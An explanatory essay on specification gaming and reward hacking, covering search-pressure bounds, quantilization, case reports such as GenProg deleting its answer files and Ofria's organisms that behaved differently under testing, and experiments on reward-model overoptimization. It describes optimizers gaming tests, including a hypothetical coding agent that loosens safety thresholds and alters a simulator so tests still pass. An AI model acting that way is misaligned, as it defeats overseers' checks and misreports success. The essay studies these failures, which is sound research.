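Lehman and colleagues attribute the looping to the fact that settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, while the textbook solution needs a delicate balance of weights and occupies a tiny part. The network is small enough to check this roughly. If each wheel's speed is proportional to the network's output for it, about 70% of the settings turn the robot the same way whichever sensor is brighter, and only about 10% turn it towards the brighter side in both cases. Most of the settings that always turn the same way would never reach the lamp, so these figures don't measure the share of working controllers, but they do show that a random setting was much more likely to spin the robot than to steer it towards the light.

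Watson and colleagues offer volume as only one of several possible explanations. Looping may also survive small changes to the weights better, and it seemed to perform better, which would favour it under selection however common it was. The robots read their sensors infrequently, so a fast robot using the textbook method could overshoot before it detected that the light had moved, whereas looping worked at higher speeds.

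Lehman and colleagues correctly classify spinning as a valid solution, since the researchers wanted robots that reached the lamp and these did. The case is still relevant to exploits because selection works the same way on exploits and valid solutions. The energy rule rewarded robots for reaching the lamp, whether or not the researchers had ever considered their design.

### Long exploits need partial credit

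Some exploits are far too rare for blind search to find. Suppose an exploit in a video game takes 12 particular actions in a row, with 18 actions available at each step. There are 18¹², or about 10¹⁵, possible sequences. If only the complete sequence earns any reward, a program that tries 20,000 random sequences a second will take about 1,800 years on average to find it.

If the game instead gives a point for each correct step, the program can find the first action in at most 18 trials, keep it, and go on to the next. Finding the whole exploit then takes at most 12 × 18 = 216 trials, or about a hundredth of a second. The exploit is equally rare in both versions, and the program understands the game no better in this one.

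When only some steps earn points, the number of trials depends mostly on the longest stretch without reward. With a point after every third correct step, the program must search four stretches of 18³ possibilities each, or at most 23,328 trials. With points only after the sixth and twelfth steps, the maximum is about 68 million trials, or nearly an hour of computing. A long exploit with frequent rewards can therefore be easier to find than a short one without any.

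Rewards for partial progress can therefore lead a program step by step to an exploit, as they did for the arm that flipped its Lego brick. But a program that accepts only improvements stops when every small change lowers its score, even if a higher score is possible elsewhere, so it can get stuck on a minor exploit or miss a much worse one.

### Why evolution is slow

Natural selection has the same difficulty with steps that bring no immediate benefit. Yudkowsky, in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, describes this and other inefficiencies with some standard formulas from population genetics. A beneficial gene spreads to a whole population of size N in about

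2 ln(N) ÷ s generations

where s is its advantage. A gene whose carriers have 3% more children takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. And it usually doesn't spread at all, because the probability that a new mutation takes over is only about 2s, or 6% here.

Adaptations with several parts take much longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have gene A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of taking over is 0.1%. In practice, A has to become common first, through an advantage of its own. When a lineage does produce something useful, such as a better snake venom, other species can't copy it.

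An evolutionary algorithm avoids some of this delay. Yudkowsky notes that in nature "genes have to do all their own work of spreading", but a program can rank the entire population and copy the winners as many times as its author likes. If it keeps the best 10 of 1,000 candidates and makes 100 copies of each, a new top scorer fills a tenth of the next generation and, leaving further mutations aside, can fill the whole population in the one after that. A gene with a 3% advantage in a natural population of 1,000 would take about 460 generations to spread that far, according to the formula.

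The algorithm still has trouble with parts that only work together. Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a programmer, who can spend an afternoon designing a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts, including some that do nothing until the others exist. One of his readers replied that blind changes can be worthwhile if each trial takes few enough resources. Yudkowsky conceded something similar in a comment under the post, where he considered genetic algorithms competitive with people at adjusting one shape to satisfy dozens of criteria at once, and passable at designing programs a few dozen lines long, but hopeless beyond that.

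Running many trials quickly makes up for a lot when each improvement raises the score, but it doesn't help much when many steps in a row leave the score unchanged. In the 12-step game without partial credit, a computer a thousand times faster would still need almost two years. So evolution's inefficiency limits which exploits it can find, but gives little protection against exploits it can reach through steps that each raise the score.

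### Limits that depend on search pressure alone

In some methods, the strength of selection caps how likely an exploit can become. In best-of-n, an output can win only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw. With 1,000 draws, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw has at most a one-in-a-million chance of winning, however badly the scorer overrates it. This cap applies to each output separately, whereas the KL formula for best-of-n limits the average shift across outputs.

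Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a cap of this kind into a design for an agent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced her design, the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, a 0.01-quantilizer from the top 1%. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If costs are never negative, it follows that

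expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 ÷ q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Suppose a person's ordinary choices would do $100 of unmeasured damage on average. A 0.1-quantilizer based on that person would do at most $1,000 on average, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most $10,000. The limit holds even in the worst case, when all the damaging actions are among the top scorers, and nobody has to know what the damage is.

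Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way. A comparison with best-of-10 shows why this is plausible. Best-of-10 has the same tenfold cap as a 0.1-quantilizer, but its choice scores higher than about 91% of the base distribution on average, compared with 95% for the quantilizer. This is because best-of-10 comes close to the cap only for the very top scorers, while the quantilizer reaches it for everything in the top tenth.

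The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary actions already carry a serious risk, ten times that risk may be unacceptable. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the caps multiply. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive decisions at q = 0.1, each sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Repeated selection weakens the cap on evolution in the same way. Keeping the best tenth of a very large population raises any design's share at most tenfold, but after nine rounds the limit is a factor of a billion. This limit doesn't account for mutation, which adds designs that weren't in the original population.

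Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the proxy objective can underrate an action. Without one, the quantilizer may pass over actions whose hidden benefits made the base distribution acceptable.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line, but the proxy objective rewarded it for staying to the right, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent stayed on the right-hand hill. Another game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points, which Carey counted as a violation. The quantilizers, which imitated only the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy objective,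 achieved more of the intended goal than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games.

Plain imitation of all the demonstrations was harder to beat. A 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Weak selection protected these systems from the worst exploits, but it didn't reliably make them better than the people they copied.

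### Why distance doesn't rank methods by risk

Since a cap on selection limits the damage, it may seem odd that KL distance alone can't rank methods by their exposure to a scorer's mistakes. Wahi even proves a bound based on distance. If the scorer's errors all lie within a range of width M, optimization can increase the average overrating by at most

M × √(KL ÷ 2)

where KL is the KL distance from the start. A method that stays close to its starting point therefore can't add much error. But the bound is only a ceiling, and Wahi shows with three outputs that it can rank two methods in the wrong order.

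All three outputs are worthless and equally likely at first, but the scorer wrongly gives the second one a point, so the average overrating is 1/3. One method can either stay put or shift to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The shift is a KL distance of 0.280, for which the bound allows overrating to rise by as much as 0.37. Overrating instead falls to 0.15, because the shift is away from the misjudged output. Another method can either stay put or shift to about 0.33, 0.4 and 0.27, a distance of only 0.013, which raises overrating to 0.4. The first method is therefore less exposed to the scorer's error, even though it can move about twenty times as far.

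Wahi does find one condition that justifies a ranking. If method B can produce every behaviour that method A can, and perhaps others, B's worst possible overrating is at least as great as A's. A more flexible optimizer may still be overrated less in a given run, because its search may miss the exploit.

### What general capability could add

A system that understands its environment can get through stretches without reward, using foresight where the simpler program relied on partial credit. A person who has read the game's source code could write down the 12-step sequence without trying any others. Even if a player knows only enough to narrow each step from 18 actions to 2 plausible ones, just 2¹² = 4,096 sequences are left, and trying them all takes a fraction of a second.

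General capability also allows a system to carry exploits between domains. A classical optimizer normally starts from nothing on every new problem, just as foxes can't inherit adaptations that evolved in snakes. A system that has learned in one setting that test files are easy to alter can try altering them in the next. Experience raises the exploit's frequency among the candidates it considers. If that frequency rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, sampling 100 candidates gives a 63% chance of finding the exploit, which would previously have taken a million. This also makes the caps less reassuring, because they only limit how much more likely an exploit becomes than it was at the start.

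Both abilities also make intended solutions easier to find. A programmer who could delete a failing test may also be able to fix the bug. General capability therefore doesn't by itself shift the balance towards exploits. The outcome depends on whether capability helps more with finding exploits or intended solutions, and on which scores higher once the system can find both.

Finding an exploit is also different from doing harm with it. The arm that flipped a Lego brick found a real flaw in its objective but harmed nobody, because it could affect only a simulated brick. A generally capable system seems likely to do more damage, since it could act in more places and foresee more ways to raise its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a mathematical argument that appears to support this.

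They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. They observe that most known reward hacking has been benign. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. In their model, an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes leaves things no worse than they were before anyone deployed an AI. Disaster comes from an agent that knows the environment perfectly and finds the exact maximum of a slightly wrong objective. In one example, a utility rewards a coding agent for reducing power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The likely result is a catastrophic blackout.

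Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much a designer must tell such an agent to keep it safe:

bits of information about the designer's wishes ≥ D ÷ a

Here a is the attainability of the most reachable outcome, meaning the average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. D is a KL distance that grows with the gap between a safe result and the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The formula divides by a because most outcomes the designer might approve in advance will turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/a safe ones before the agent can expect to reach any of them.

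If a safe result means a value of at least 0.5, an arbitrary goal gives a value of about 0.01, and attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figures to be far larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

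The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. In practice, someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a slightly different one. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic generalization to later work, along with objectives that the designer keeps correcting while the agent acts.

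Even if one accepts these assumptions, "capability" in the paper is narrower than general capability. It means accurate knowledge of one environment combined with exact maximization, and the model doesn't measure performance across unfamiliar domains. Marklund and colleagues limit capability with a setting they describe as optimization pressure, which controls how far the agent may move from uninformed behaviour. They prove that, under a mild condition, some level of pressure combined with some proxy objective that carries very little information does better than having no AI. Their result thus supports a link between harm and competence, but it doesn't separate knowledge from search pressure or show that harm requires competence across many domains.

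Breadth may still matter in practice. A system whose environment is the whole economy can hardly know it well without being competent in many fields. But a controller that understood one power grid perfectly and nothing else would count as highly capable in the model, and it could cause the same blackout.

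## Case reports of crude search surpassing its designers

In principle, then, a program with no general capability can find things its designers would miss. The famous cases give some idea of what such programs found in practice and how much computing it took. Many of the results were exploits, but others were designs that did what the researchers wanted. Those designs also count as evidence of search power, because a search that matches experts at a design task is hard to call weak in that domain.

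### A million points in Q*bert

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) tested whether an evolution strategy, a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s, could keep up with a more specialized method from OpenAI on eight Atari games. One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one while avoiding enemies.

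The algorithm trains a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers that turns screen images into joystick moves. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each and has each one play a game. It averages the 50 top scorers, giving the better ones more weight, and starts the next round from the result. Each run took ten hours on 400 processors. Chrabaszcz and colleagues put the limit for a run in the thousands of rounds, and a thousand rounds would take 798,000 games.

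In one of the three Q*bert runs, the network completed the first level and then hopped about seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The platforms blinked and the score rose quickly, reaching almost a million by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly.

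The network couldn't use the exploit reliably. In 30 more games from slightly different starts, it scored low in 22. The average was 263,242, roughly what eight scores of nearly a million and 22 low ones would give.

The algorithm also found a less spectacular trick. The network's character waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, this cost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn another. Lehman and colleagues instead describe a known bug that stops the game from counting the lost life. In both accounts, the network could repeat the cycle until time ran out.

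Lehman and colleagues add that the game's original developers didn't know about the blinking-platform bug after decades of play, but note that those developers had made a different version. Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game, told the BBC that he didn't know the ported code and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. The bug could even be in the software that emulates the old console. Still, the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* reports that no human player is believed to have found either trick.

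The same algorithm did badly at some of the other games. In Seaquest, it sent its submarine to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out. In Enduro, a driving game, it stayed in the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. One of its three Pong runs produced a network that lost on average. So the algorithm found something in Q*bert that people had apparently missed for decades, even though it was not a strong player of Atari games in general.

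### Errors in simulators and tests

Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology, used genetic programming to evolve programs for stopping an aircraft on a runway (*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, 1998). Genetic programming is a type of evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are themselves computer programs. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and a computer adjusts the braking pressure on the drums every 10 metres. The aircraft has to stop within 335 metres without straining the cable, the airframe or the pilot too much. Each run had a population of 1,000 programs, lasted 200 generations and tested every program on 25 simulated landings, for a total of about 5 million landings.

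Feldt expected good controllers to take many generations. According to Lehman and colleagues, nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These controllers applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore calculated no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score.

The controllers in Feldt's published experiment were much less impressive. He did 80 runs in five days and tested the best program from each on 10,000 landings. The best of these programs passed 96% of the landings, the average program 87% and the worst 64%. An overflow was evidently far easier to find than a good way to brake an aircraft. Feldt warns in the paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every program the process produces depends on it.

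GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving it. It makes altered versions of the program, and the versions that pass more of the user's tests get more offspring. Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Labs on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

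In other experiments, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and without them the test gave every program full marks.

This last case is odd because selection can't have favoured the deletion. The program that deleted the files got the same perfect score as all its rivals. The deletion required only one random change in one candidate and an experiment that let candidates delete the files used to grade them. Trying many programs can be risky even if the scoring does very little to favour the exploit.

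Karl Sims's virtual creatures, presented in 1994, are probably the most famous products of digital evolution. Each had a body of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved the joints, and the algorithm evolved both together. Sims selected some creatures for swimming. His simulator calculated motion with a simple method whose errors built up at high speeds, so creatures that twitched small body parts very quickly got free energy and shot through the water. Others, selected for jumping, knocked two of their own corners together in a way that triggered a fault in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these errors, the algorithm produced many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

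### Scores with a loophole and no bug

Some exploits needed no error in the code. When Sims wanted creatures that could travel over land, he scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of them adding a somersault to get further. Falling over is physically realistic, and it let the towers score without taking a step. A 20-metre tower that topples and stays flat moves its centre about 10 metres horizontally, an average of 1 metre per second over the ten seconds. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring.

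Lehman and colleagues describe a similar problem in lens design. Another research group had used a different kind of algorithm to identify two families of lens systems as probably the best possible. An evolutionary algorithm found a design that beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to set a maximum.

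A reinforcement learning agent controlled the CoastRunners boat. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and assumed that a player's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timed to knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, this was also more than anyone could score by finishing the course normally.

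As far as anyone has reported, the game was working as its makers intended. As with the flipped Lego brick, the flaw was in the objective, because OpenAI had mistakenly used the score as a measure of racing.

### Designs that did the job

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, avoided simulator bugs by testing every candidate on a real chip. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), he used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a 100-cell corner of a chip that software can rewire. Each configuration was a string of 1,800 bits, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possibilities. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

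Thompson gave the circuit no clock and no external components, though a clock or a few such components would have made the task trivial. The circuit had to distinguish signals whose periods were about 100,000 times as long as the few nanoseconds a cell takes to respond. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible."

The population was only 50 circuits, and each took five seconds to test. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the last visible errors had gone, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after about 250,000 tests. The experiment took two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop computer while he worked on something else.

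Thompson had put some effort into the score, though. An earlier version only checked whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and it failed. The successful version measured average voltages, so that small improvements counted. He also had to correct for a quirk in the measurements that gave some credit to circuits that just copied their input to their output. Without the correction, the search got stuck on these useless circuits. So this experiment also had an exploit available, and it succeeded partly because Thompson removed it.

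The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them affected the result even though no wires connected them to the output. Thompson suggests that they may have worked through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range it had experienced during evolution. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The circuit was a valid solution for one piece of silicon, but it was overfitted for a manufacturer who wanted a design for any chip of that type. Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed much more silicon, but concedes that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

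The elbow-walking robot also did something researchers had thought impossible. According to Lehman and colleagues, Antoine Cully's team wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking after damage.

The researchers first evolved a wide variety of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, using an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The algorithm sorted gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and kept the fastest one for every combination. The researchers assumed that no gait would keep all six feet off the ground all the time, but the algorithm found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

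NASA's evolved antenna allows a more direct comparison, because a contractor designed an antenna by conventional methods for the same mission, Space Technology 5. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, used two evolutionary algorithms, one of which allowed the antenna's arms to branch. They built the best design from each and found both "comparable in performance" to the contractor's. In the abstract of another paper, Hornby, Lohn and Linden write that both "outperformed" it. Even by the more cautious account, the search matched professionals working on the same problem. Three copies of an evolved antenna flew on the mission in 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space.

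The evolutionary approach also adapted well when the mission's requirements changed during flight tests of the first antennas, though people still supplied the knowledge of what the mission needed. According to Tech Briefs, the team made small changes to the algorithms, mostly to the fitness functions, and had designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month.

Researchers have tried to collect such successes systematically. Since 2004, an annual contest nicknamed the Humies has offered cash prizes for results from evolutionary computation that compete with human work. According to the Human-Competitive Awards website, one way to qualify is to produce something that could be patented today as a new invention. Genetic Programming Inc.'s *Definition of "Human-Competitive"* requires a result to earn the label on its merits, with no credit for being machine-made.

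The undated list *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming* includes 21 cases in which the program infringed or duplicated the function of an already patented invention. 15 of those inventions were from the twentieth century. Only two of the 36 results were patentable new inventions. Reinventing a patented device is a considerable achievement for a program with no engineering knowledge, but a "human-competitive" result of this kind matches a human inventor without surpassing one.

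Reinforcement learning has produced systems that surpass experts at a single game. One of them, OpenAI Five, beat top Dota 2 players, but ordinary players soon found gaps that its enormous search had left.

### Did the programs outsearch people?

In most of these cases, the designers weren't searching for exploits, so it isn't quite fair to say that the programs outsearched them. Feldt wanted brake controllers and had no reason to try to overflow his own simulator. The people whose CoastRunners scores OpenAI used for comparison were presumably trying to win races. If told to ignore the race and collect points, some of them might have found the lagoon too.

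Several exploits were also much easier than the real task. A programmer who wanted to fool the sorting test could probably think of the empty list in a minute, and anyone can see that a tall object covers some ground when it falls over. In such cases the program found a solution that people could easily have found but hadn't looked for, so we can't infer much about how powerful the search was.

The designers also usually fixed the problem quickly. Sims gave his creatures time to settle. The makers of NERO, a video game in which players train evolving robots, found their robots wiggling up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. After they fixed it, the robots went back to walking around walls. A quick fix shows only that people can understand a flaw once a search has exposed it. Finding the flaw may be much harder, just as solving a puzzle is harder than checking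 the answer.

Some flaws had survived years of use by people who knew the subject well. Q*bert is one example, subject to the reservations about its different versions. Lehman and colleagues give two others from science. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They scored candidates with their own carefully vetted energy model, and the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, with a standard criterion in geology as the fitness function. The evolved layouts scored very well, but an expert said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data would accept them.

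These models had presumably worked well enough because the people using them never proposed anything so absurd. A physicist, for example, wouldn't ask how much energy a group of atoms would have if they all occupied the same point. Experts had been using common sense to exclude such candidates, and nobody had built those exclusions into the models. An algorithm without common sense exposed the omission as soon as it began proposing candidates, so in this respect its lack of general capability made the flaw easier to find.

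### When a patch led to another exploit

The physicists working with Punch changed their model so that atoms could no longer overlap. The algorithm then found another solution that scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Peter Krcah had a similar experience when he bred virtual creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that could jump 7 cm, but some produced tall towers that didn't move at all. Krcah then switched to measuring how far the creature's lowest block got from the ground, and the scores improved almost tenfold. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

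Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, cope with mutations when they can't evolve to reproduce faster. He needed several attempts to stop them from getting faster. In one attempt, his system tested each mutant separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then the copying rates began to rise again. The organisms had evolved to respond to the particular inputs in the test by not copying themselves, so they passed.

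Ofria changed the test to use the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms then performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still gain from faster copying once it had passed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that was about to copy itself faster than its ancestors had.

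Lehman and colleagues compare these organisms to animals playing dead, though no organism had to know that a test existed. The test removed the organisms that copied quickly under its conditions, which left those that copied slowly there and quickly elsewhere. Because the test was itself a form of selection, repeating it favored whatever it failed to detect.

The repeated failures are better evidence of search power than a single exploit, because after the first one the designers knew that something was wrong and were trying to fix it. Ofria's search got around his fixes twice, even though it had no representation of him. He eventually stopped the exploits, as did Sims and the researchers using GenProg. The valid designs also allow a good comparison with human designers, because people had worked on the same problems or had considered them and declared them impossible.

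"Outsearched" fairly describes the elbow-walking robot, and Ofria's organisms up to his final fix. "Matched" is safer for the antenna. The empty list and the falling towers show only that the programs tried options nobody else had bothered to check. Most of the programs were inefficient, but these judgments don't depend on their efficiency.

### What the anecdotes leave out

All of these stories were published because someone found them interesting. Lehman and colleagues call their 32 accounts, picked from 90 submissions, a "greatest hits" collection, and nobody knows how many other experiments produced no such surprises. The human-competitive awards have the same selection bias, because people enter their successes.

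Failed runs are especially hard to count. Lehman and colleagues note that academic papers usually report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one. This leaves out both the exploits that researchers found and fixed along the way and the searches that got nowhere. Exploits that nobody noticed are missing too, since a slightly wrong controller with a good score may pass for a success, whereas a falling tower is obvious on video. These omissions bias the record in different directions, so the 32 anecdotes can't be used to estimate how often searches find exploits.

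Chrabaszcz and colleagues come closer to providing one, because they chose their eight Atari games to cover different levels of difficulty, not to look for exploits. Their main comparison included 24 runs of the simple evolution strategy, three per game, and only one run's score suggests that it found the million-point bug. The same algorithm usually found nothing so remarkable, though 24 runs are far too few to generalize from and this count covers only that bug.

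Their results also hint that the search budget matters. The best Q*bert run averaged 8,000 points after at most two hours on 400 processors, while the best ten-hour run averaged 263,242. OpenAI's method, which the researchers rebuilt and ran for the same ten hours, reached only 12,775. With three runs of each method, luck could easily explain the difference between them.

Lehman and colleagues also warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning the outcome, and ask them to make allowances for experimenters who didn't foresee an exploit. The skeptic's belief that a flaw must have been enormous if a crude search found it is particularly vulnerable to this bias. However, the people reporting these cases are judging their own surprise. Lehman and colleagues trust them to report it accurately, but suggest surveying researchers to find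 out how common such surprises are.

A case report also can't show which feature of an optimizer was responsible for the result. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, raised this doubt about his own work after evolving 400 brake controllers. Many failed on the same landings, perhaps because those landings were hard. But the programs had no memory they could use freely, and he thought that with such memory they might have failed on different landings. Similarly, each case report describes what one algorithm did in one environment with one score, so it can't show whether a more capable system in the same environment would have found the exploit sooner, ignored it or found a worse one.

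## Experiments that vary search and capability

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) changed one trait of an optimizer while holding the rest fixed. By their account, little earlier work had systematically studied when reward hacking occurs.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings. The agents controlled some of the cars on a highway, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, played the Atari shooting game Riverraid, or set social distancing rules during an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. For each setting, the researchers wrote a "true" reward that stood for the intended goal and at least one proxy reward that differed from it in a plausible way. Some of the nine proxies gave too little weight to a consideration such as lane changes.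 Others replaced the right quantity with a related one, or measured traffic on only one part of the road. The researchers trained the agents on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

The researchers made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the setting. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five cases, the drop was sudden. Networks behaved acceptably up to a certain size, but larger ones did something different and much worse.

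The clearest example is a highway simulation in which the agent controls a car that has to merge from a ramp. The intended goal was a short average commute, but the proxy used average speed instead of commuting time. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and stayed there. Suppose ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all eleven travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other ten can travel at 28, and the average over all eleven is about 25.5. Staying on the ramp therefore raises the average speed, even though that car never completes its commute.

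The flaw here was in the reward, not the simulator. Pan and colleagues chose a network with a single hidden layer of four units as their example of acceptable driving on this task.

Some of the other cases look less like exploits. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward was lower only because it included a political penalty, on the theory that people resent restrictions when they see few signs of illness. Many people would prefer the larger network's policy. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward represented a patient who wanted the cheapest treatment. The safer treatment cost more, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

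In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their true reward rose as well. Some agents also found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock keeps running, which earned them a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

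In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even in fully trained agents, so the proxies were not simply bad. Only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation. A correlation reflects the situations an agent usually meets, and is a poor guide to the one unusual behaviour that scores highest.

### What grew with the networks

Pan and colleagues also tried three ways to strengthen an agent other than enlarging its network. They trained a Riverraid agent for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Their summary lists this proxy among the four harmless ones, so longer training apparently exposed a flaw that larger networks had not. They also let the driving agent choose its acceleration more precisely, which left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.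 When they gave the epidemic agent better information by testing more of the population, the proxy reward hardly changed and the true reward fell slightly.

These experiments mostly varied search power in one domain, although the abstract describes the results as being about "more capable agents". The researchers use "optimization power" to mean how wide a range of policies an agent can effectively search, and none of their agents could do anything outside its own simulation. The agent that parked on the ramp had no more information about commuting than the agent that merged, but it could represent more kinds of driving, one of which scored higher than merging.

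These results are awkward for the skeptical argument. If "weak" means searching poorly, the weak optimizers in these experiments often behaved better than the strong ones.

### Two language models and one flawed scorer

Gao and colleagues studied the same problem in language models, where the proxy is usually a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments to plot whole curves would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices in 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

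The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, they fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gold score relative to the start. A larger α means optimization brings more real improvement, and a larger β means the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that d. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

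The fall itself needs an explanation, because plain noise in the scorer would not cause one. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then each extra point on the proxy brings, on average,

Var(gold) ÷ (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of real improvement. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real, and the gold score still never goes down. Gao and colleagues think it went down mainly because optimization produced answers unlike those that the proxy had learned from. A proxy that has seen only cases where the longer answer was better, for example, may go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

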